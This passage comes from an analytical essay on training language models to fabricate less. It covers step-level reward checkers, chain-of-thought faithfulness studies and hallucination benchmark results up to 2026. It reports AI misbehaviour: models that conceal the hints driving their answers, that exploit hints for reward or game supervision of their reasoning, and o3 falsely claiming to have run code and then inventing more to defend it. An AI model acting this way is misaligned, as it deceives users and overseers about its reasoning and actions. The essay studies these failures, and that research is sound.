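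The results also depend on the checker. When people annotated 200 responses sentence by sentence, HHEM-2.1 had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%, so it missed some errors and raised some false alarms. Resampling is particularly sensitive to checker errors because it has to find the first bad sentence. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, tested how well models find the first bad step in 100 logical arguments of 7 to 10 steps. They planted an error in each argument and recomputed the later steps to follow from it. GPT-5 judged 87% of steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 58% of the arguments. For Gemini 3.1, the figures were 94% and 83%. Compounding errors are enough to explain the gap between the two measures, since a judge that is right about 87% of steps will get five in a row right only about half the time.

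### Using agreement instead of evidence

Hu and colleagues need no source. They argue that many false steps concern facts the model has already learned. To measure this, they had a larger model find the false step in each wrong solution and rewrite it as a separate question. If the smaller model answered that question correctly, they concluded that the surrounding reasoning had caused the error. These cases made up nearly 70% of the errors by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, while missing knowledge accounted for about 11%.

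A second test supports the idea, since adding irrelevant conditions to school mathematics problems lowered the model's accuracy from 90% to 75%. But the errors in the first test came from a dataset the researchers otherwise use for mathematical training, and missing knowledge would presumably cause a much larger share of errors on questions about obscure people.

Their method, SSC-GRPO, uses the several responses that GRPO already samples for each question. The model being trained judges whether each of the other responses supports a given step (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). The step's consistency score is a weighted sum of these judgments, with a weight of 0.8 for responses that reached the right answer and 0.2 for the rest. The method then multiplies the response's advantage *A* by

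*w* = 1 + sgn(*A*) · 0.05 · *z*,

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the step's consistency exceeds the response's average, and sgn(*A*) is 1 or −1 depending on the sign of *A*. The method also keeps *w* between 0.8 and 1.2.

The adjustment is very small. Even if the other responses give Brandt's birth year as 1935 and agree with the rest of the novelist response, the false date still gets more than 90% of the normal upward push. If they all repeat 1931, the false date counts as consistent. Strengthening the adjustment by raising the factor from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered accuracy on all four mathematics tests, and training collapsed without the scaling and the limits on *w*.

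The table compares the methods on the three factual tests. Each cell gives the scores on HaluEval, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA.

| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.0 / 18.5 / 9.1 | 65.0 / 45.9 / 16.4 | 65.3 / 35.5 / 15.7 |
| GRPO, answers only | 51.1 / 19.6 / 9.7 | 69.8 / 54.5 / 17.8 | 69.8 / 40.3 / 23.8 |
| FSPO | 54.3 / 18.7 / 10.9 | 73.4 / 49.1 / 18.7 | 68.9 / 41.1 / 25.2 |
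| SSC-GRPO | 52.4 / 21.2 / 10.6 | 71.1 / 55.3 / 19.5 | 71.4 / 42.8 / 24.3 |

SSC-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO in all nine comparisons, but only by 0.6 to 2.6 points, and Hu and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs. For most of these results, training on answers accounts for more of the total gain than the step scores do. Errors on known facts fell from 23% of all responses with the untrained model to 17% with SSC-GRPO, but ordinary GRPO might have achieved some of that reduction. Each training step took about 45% longer than with GRPO.

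### When rewarding the reasoning doesn't help

Wang and colleagues trained two small models to write long answers without unsupported claims, and tried three versions of the reward. The first checked every claim in both the reasoning and the answer. The second left out the reasoning. The third had the model summarize its reasoning and checked only the summary.

Checking the full reasoning improved accuracy on questions about a supplied document but reduced it on LongFact, where the model answers from memory. The paper concludes that the gains were negligible for the computing power required. It suggests that the checker may have treated tentative thoughts as final claims. A model that writes "Perhaps it was 1931. No, 1935" has corrected itself, but a claim-by-claim check would count an error. If the checker did this, the reward discouraged the model from considering and rejecting possibilities.

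Later experiments used the summary version. Compared with ignoring the reasoning, it raised claim precision on biographies from 52% to 76% for Qwen3-4B but lowered it from 33% to 27% for MiMo-7B.

Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from whether the model can see the evidence. If the answer is in a supplied passage, the model can avoid unsupported sentences by reading more carefully, and a penalty encourages that. In this setting, FaithRL worked and Wang's full check helped. When a model answers from memory, it may have no correct fact to replace the false one. The penalty then mostly teaches it to leave things out or refuse, as in KnowRL.

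Response length is another likely cause. FSPO and FaithRL limited responses to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) and asked for brief answers. Wang and colleagues allowed sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, which leaves room for many more discarded ideas that a checker could wrongly count as claims.

The effect of model size is less clear. FaithRL raised the share of faithful answers by 14 percentage points for the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2 for Qwen3-0.6B and 1 for Qwen3-1.7B. The gains follow how much room each model had to improve rather than its size. The main experiments all used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. No study varied the evidence, length and model separately, so these explanations are tentative.

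### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Every sentence in a chain of thought can be true and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. If the user had added "I think it's Brandt", a model might choose Brandt for that reason and then write two correct birth dates. The result would pass all of the step checks above.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured how often 12 open reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints pointing to a particular option, such as a user's opinion or a note in the question's metadata. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all the models, it was 54% for hints that appealed to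 a user's opinion.

In the 2025 experiment that Young built on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Some newer models have higher rates, but their reasoning isn't necessarily more faithful, because the rate depends on how responses are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rate varied by 13 percentage points. For hints based on a user's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

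These tests use artificial hints, and ordinary reasoning may be more reliable. According to the review of earlier work in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. The review also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A reward for true sentences would also reward that extra text.

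Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does, and rewarding reasoning for how it looks can make that reasoning less informative. In the 2025 experiment, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite a separate finding that supervising the reasoning directly can bring modest gains but also encourage models to game the supervision.

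A more direct approach is to reward reasoning that predicts the model's own behavior. *Position* (2026) proposes training on tests that change whatever the reasoning named as decisive and check whether the answer changes accordingly. If a model says it chose Brandt because of her birth date, its answer should change when the question is altered to make her younger than Moser. Such tests would measure whether the stated reasons affect the answer, but a model could pass while relying on a false date, so its facts would still need to be checked.

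## What released models show

Most of the training experiments described so far used models with no more than 8 billion parameters. It is hard to tell whether the results hold for commercial chatbots, because developers rarely publish tests of one model before and after a single change in training. A new release usually differs from the last one in size, data, reasoning and tools as well as in its rewards. Public results can show whether released models fabricate less, and whether they do so by abstaining, but they are much weaker evidence about the cause.

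### OpenAI's figures from o1 to GPT-5

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. According to their system card, both fabricated more than their predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, an internal set of questions on public facts about people.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong share of answers given | 25% | 36% | 57% |

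The last two rows assume that OpenAI divided by the total number of questions, as it did for short answers in the GPT-5 system card. Under that assumption, for every hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give o1 a score of 31 and o3 a score of 26.

OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones, but that the cause needed more research. It attributed o4-mini's result to small models' more limited knowledge. The loss of refusals resembles the hallucination tax that Song, Shi and Zhao measured, but OpenAI didn't publish a version of o3 trained differently, so there is no comparison to show whether the training caused it.

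The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reported that, on prompts typical of ChatGPT use and with web browsing, gpt-5-thinking's share of false claims was 65% lower than o3's, and 78% fewer of its responses contained a major error. On three tests of long factual answers, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without browsing. The improvement was much smaller on the short questions in SimpleQA. Without browsing, o3 was right on 54% of them and wrong on 46%, while gpt-5-thinking was right on 55% and wrong on 40%.

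One possible reason for the difference is that a model writing a long answer can leave out doubtful facts and still look helpful. On a SimpleQA question, a model can only guess or refuse when unsure, and gpt-5-thinking refused only about one question in twenty. OpenAI said it trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when they rely on their own knowledge. It didn't describe the rewards in enough detail to compare them with the published methods, or show results with either kind of training removed.

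### Actions that never happened

Reasoning models also claimed to have done things they had not done. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running code. When users questioned the results, it made up more claims to defend them. In some conversations it said it had run the program on its own laptop and copied the output into the chat.

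Transluce suggested a cause specific to this kind of model. OpenAI's software removed the model's chain of thought from the conversation after each turn. When a user asked "How did you get that number?", the model could no longer see its earlier reasoning, so it had to admit this or make something up. Rewarding correct answers does not encourage the model to admit it.

In training GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as coding problems with no solution or tasks with broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. This trained the model to be honest about its own actions rather than about facts. In conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI classed 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, down from 4.8% for o3.

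That is a drop of a little over half, compared with about nine-tenths on the earlier test, in which OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. The earlier test was much closer to the training tasks, so the larger drop there is what one would expect if the new reward worked best on cases like those it covered. OpenAI's description comes closer than most to linking a reward with a result, though the two models differ in many other ways.

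### Wrong answers per hundred questions

For the models of 2026, the most comparable figures come from AA-Omniscience, because Artificial Analysis puts the same questions to every model. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model didn't get right, so the number of wrong answers per hundred questions is

rate × (100 − percentage correct) / 100,

with the rate in percent.

Press reports often leave out this step. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, presented 4.2% as the rate at which Google's newest model hallucinates on factual questions. The figure matches Carbon's medium reasoning setting, and at the high setting the rate is 11%. Voss also wrote that the model got at least 45% of the questions right, so 4.2% works out at no more than 2.3 wrong answers per hundred. (Voss called Carbon unreleased, but Google had made it generally available three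 days earlier, according to Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*.)

The hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could be misread in the opposite way. In the spring of 2026, commentators put it at 86%, meaning that the model gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it didn't answer correctly and declined to answer the rest. Artificial Analysis listed its accuracy at 57%, then the highest of any model. If the 86% is right, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly.

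The table converts these and later results. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and that month's leaderboard by Jackson and colleagues. The newer ones come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the current leaderboard. Some entries follow from a model's net score (correct minus wrong). The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

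| Model (reasoning setting) | Test version | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57% | 86% | 37 | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 1 | 63% | 51% | 19 | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1 | 67% | 73% | 24 | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1 | 50% | 15% | 8 | 13% |
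| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1.1 | 65% | 50% | 17 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | 57% | 12 | 13% |

Argon's two rows show why the version matters. At the same setting, it went from about 8 wrong answers per hundred to 2, while GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate barely moved, from 51% to 50%. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped easy questions, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or mistaken ones. A cautious model makes few errors, so faulty questions could account for a large part of its total, and correcting them would lower its rate much more than that of a model that guesses often. Other changes to the questions may also have contributed.

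### Knowing more or guessing less

A model can give fewer wrong answers by knowing more or by abstaining more. OpenAI's models seem to have relied mainly on each in turn. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, wrong answers fell from 49 to 37 per hundred questions, even though the hallucination rate rose. GPT-5.5 guessed just as readily when it didn't know the answer, but it knew more.

GPT-6 Astra gave 19 wrong answers, 18 fewer than GPT-5.5. If it had kept GPT-5.5's rate of 86%, its higher accuracy alone would have reduced wrong answers to about 32. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for roughly 5 of the 18, and less guessing for the other 13. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also noted a significant fall in hallucinations, although the independent tests it covered found no major advances overall.

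Google's models changed more abruptly. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the benchmark with a net score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed mainly to its accuracy. It answered a little over half of the questions correctly and roughly 40% incorrectly. Ten months later, Argon gave about 6 fewer right answers per hundred questions and more than 30 fewer wrong ones. If Gemini 3 Pro had cut its errors that far by refusing questions at random, it would have lost most of its right answers. Carbon then raised accuracy by 10 points over Argon but gave 2 or 3 more wrong answers per hundred.

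Relative to its rivals, Anthropic has moved in the other direction, from a low hallucination rate towards high accuracy. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 now leads because it has the highest accuracy, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on that measure. Google's models have the lowest hallucination rates among the strong models. The industry has therefore not moved steadily towards abstention. How readily a model guesses seems to depend on decisions that each company makes anew for each release.

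Fable 5.2 gives 21 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon at its high setting, and about 7 more wrong ones. It is the better choice except in uses where a wrong answer does nearly three times as much harm as a right one does good.

The hallucination rate alone can be misleading. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%. Such a small model can hold few of the facts in the test, so it must have declined to answer nearly every question. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for a model that was also among the most accurate. A model with 55% accuracy and a 91% rate, for example, would give 41 wrong answers per hundred questions.

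### Conversations that need citations

AA-Omniscience consists of single short questions with no web access, so it can't measure how often a chatbot invents something in a long reply or misuses a source. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. The model being tested has to cite a source for its factual claims, and a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions.

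A judging program then searches the web, opens the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs, and checks whether they support what the model wrote. Ravichander and colleagues left this half of the citation check for later. A real court ruling cited for a claim it doesn't support counts as an error, just as an invented ruling does.

The best system tested on HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports about 60% for the same model without search and 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. Both models have since had several successors, so these figures don't describe the best chatbots of late 2026. They also don't belong in the table above, because HalluHard grades cited claims in long replies on deliberately hard subjects, and a model's rate on it can't be converted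 into a share of wrong trivia answers.

Fan and colleagues found that even models with search still often made claims that the cited material didn't support. Search gives a model real pages to cite, but the model can still attribute to them things they don't contain. If these errors became more common as invented references became rarer, that would be displaced fabrication, but a single round of testing can't establish whether they did.

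Errors also spread from one turn to the next. If a chatbot names a nonexistent ruling in its first reply and the user asks about the judge's reasoning, it is easiest for the chatbot to invent the reasoning too. Most of the training methods described earlier score one reply to one prompt, so they don't directly reward a model for later admitting that the ruling doesn't exist.

### The questions people ask chatbots

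The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 ordinary civic questions every day for ten weeks, and reported the results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026). The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Fact-checkers graded the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

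The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But they repeatedly presented old figures or policies as current, and gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a few cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

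These results cover only 22 questions, all about Britain, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for chatbots in general. They do show failures that the usual rewards would miss. A reward model trained on last year's comparisons may give a higher score to an answer that states last year's benefit rate. A claim checker might accept an answer that leaves out that a rule applies only in England, because it will find a government page that supports the rule and may not detect the omission.

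In one experiment, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5 each question twice and withheld the answers that disagreed. This method could in principle catch some of the errors of a chatbot that answers a question wrongly one day and correctly the next. But chatbots with web access may also find different pages on different days, so a changed answer doesn't always mean the model was guessing.

### Other explanations for the changes

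Size accounts for part of the progress. When Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in November 2025, Artificial Analysis suggested that its scale might be the reason, since Elon Musk had said it had 3 trillion parameters. A model that stores more facts gives fewer wrong answers even if it is just as willing to guess. This explanation fits the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but it fits Argon poorly, because Argon's accuracy was 5 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's.

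Web search can make answers much more factual without any change to the model; it halved Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard. Someone who compares a chatbot that searches with an older one that didn't may credit this gain to better training. Search can't explain GPT-5's improvement on long answers without browsing, or the AA-Omniscience results, since Artificial Analysis gives the models no tools on that test.

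The length of reasoning also affects how often models answer wrongly, and the effect differs between models. Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at the medium setting and 11% at the high one, so longer reasoning at least doubled its wrong answers per hundred questions, possibly because it produced candidate answers to questions the model would otherwise have declined. Fable 5.2 showed no such increase between its high and max settings, where accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and wrong answers fell from about 13 to 12 per hundred. A comparison between two releases can therefore depend on which setting the tester picked, and one company's "high" may involve less reasoning than another's.

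The prompt could also create the appearance of progress. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction to answer only when confident, so a model that has become better at following instructions will abstain more often on this test. It may still guess when a user asks the same question without that instruction. Running the questions with and without the instruction would separate better instruction following from real progress.

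Developers may also tune their models to benchmarks they know customers will look at. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, and the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. For models at the top of the table, this weighting can reward abstaining more than answering correctly. Suppose Anthropic could change Fable 5.2's behavior on 1% of the questions, all of which it now gets wrong. Teaching it the right answers would add about 0.21 points to its index score, but teaching it to abstain would add about 0.24. This is because the hallucination rate is measured only over questions the model doesn't answer correctly, and each right answer makes that group smaller.

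Other parts of the index do less to discourage fabrication. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that makes up 15% of the index, the rubric judge can't see the sources, so it is instructed to assess citations by whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed". A plausible citation to the wrong document could therefore pass, though the judge may still catch a wrong figure if the rubric lists the right one. On a separate set of legal tasks, Artificial Analysis checks the work against the source documents and gives no credit if it contains any material hallucination.

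There is little evidence about how much tuning has happened. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991. This is weak evidence against tuning, because Artificial Analysis had removed the questions it published with the first version, and it calculated the correlation when the new version launched, before developers had time to train on the new public questions. In any case, a model tuned to abstain on this style of question would do equally well on both sets. That kind of tuning would be a real improvement for users only if the caution carried over to other questions.

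### Evidence that would settle the cause

A developer could answer most of these objections by taking two copies of a partly trained model and continuing to train both with the same data and computing power, adding the factuality reward for only one. Repeating each run a few times would show how much results vary by chance.

The developer would then need to publish the result for every question, because totals don't show which answers changed. Suppose right answers fell from 55 to 50 per hundred questions and wrong ones from 40 to 20. The model might have declined 5 questions it used to get right, or it might have declined 15 of those and learned 10 new answers. Only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish these cases, and the published figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini don't include one.

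Both versions should answer with search on and off, with and without an instruction to abstain, and with the same limit on reasoning. The earlier checks for displaced fabrication, such as counting lost true claims and testing how many errors readers catch, would also apply to both.

The Allen Institute for AI published its Tülu 3 models in 2024 with copies from each stage of training. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 47% after supervised fine-tuning, 56% after preference training and 55% after reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked. Its score on PopQA, which tests recall of facts about both well-known and obscure subjects, stayed at 29% throughout. Preference training therefore helped this model avoid popular misconceptions, as it had helped InstructGPT, but didn't improve its recall. The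 scores don't separate wrong answers from refusals, but anyone can download the copies and run a test that does.

A company that wants to keep its models private could give an outside tester temporary access to the two versions. Artificial Analysis tested Carbon almost two weeks before Google made it generally available, so this kind of access is practical.
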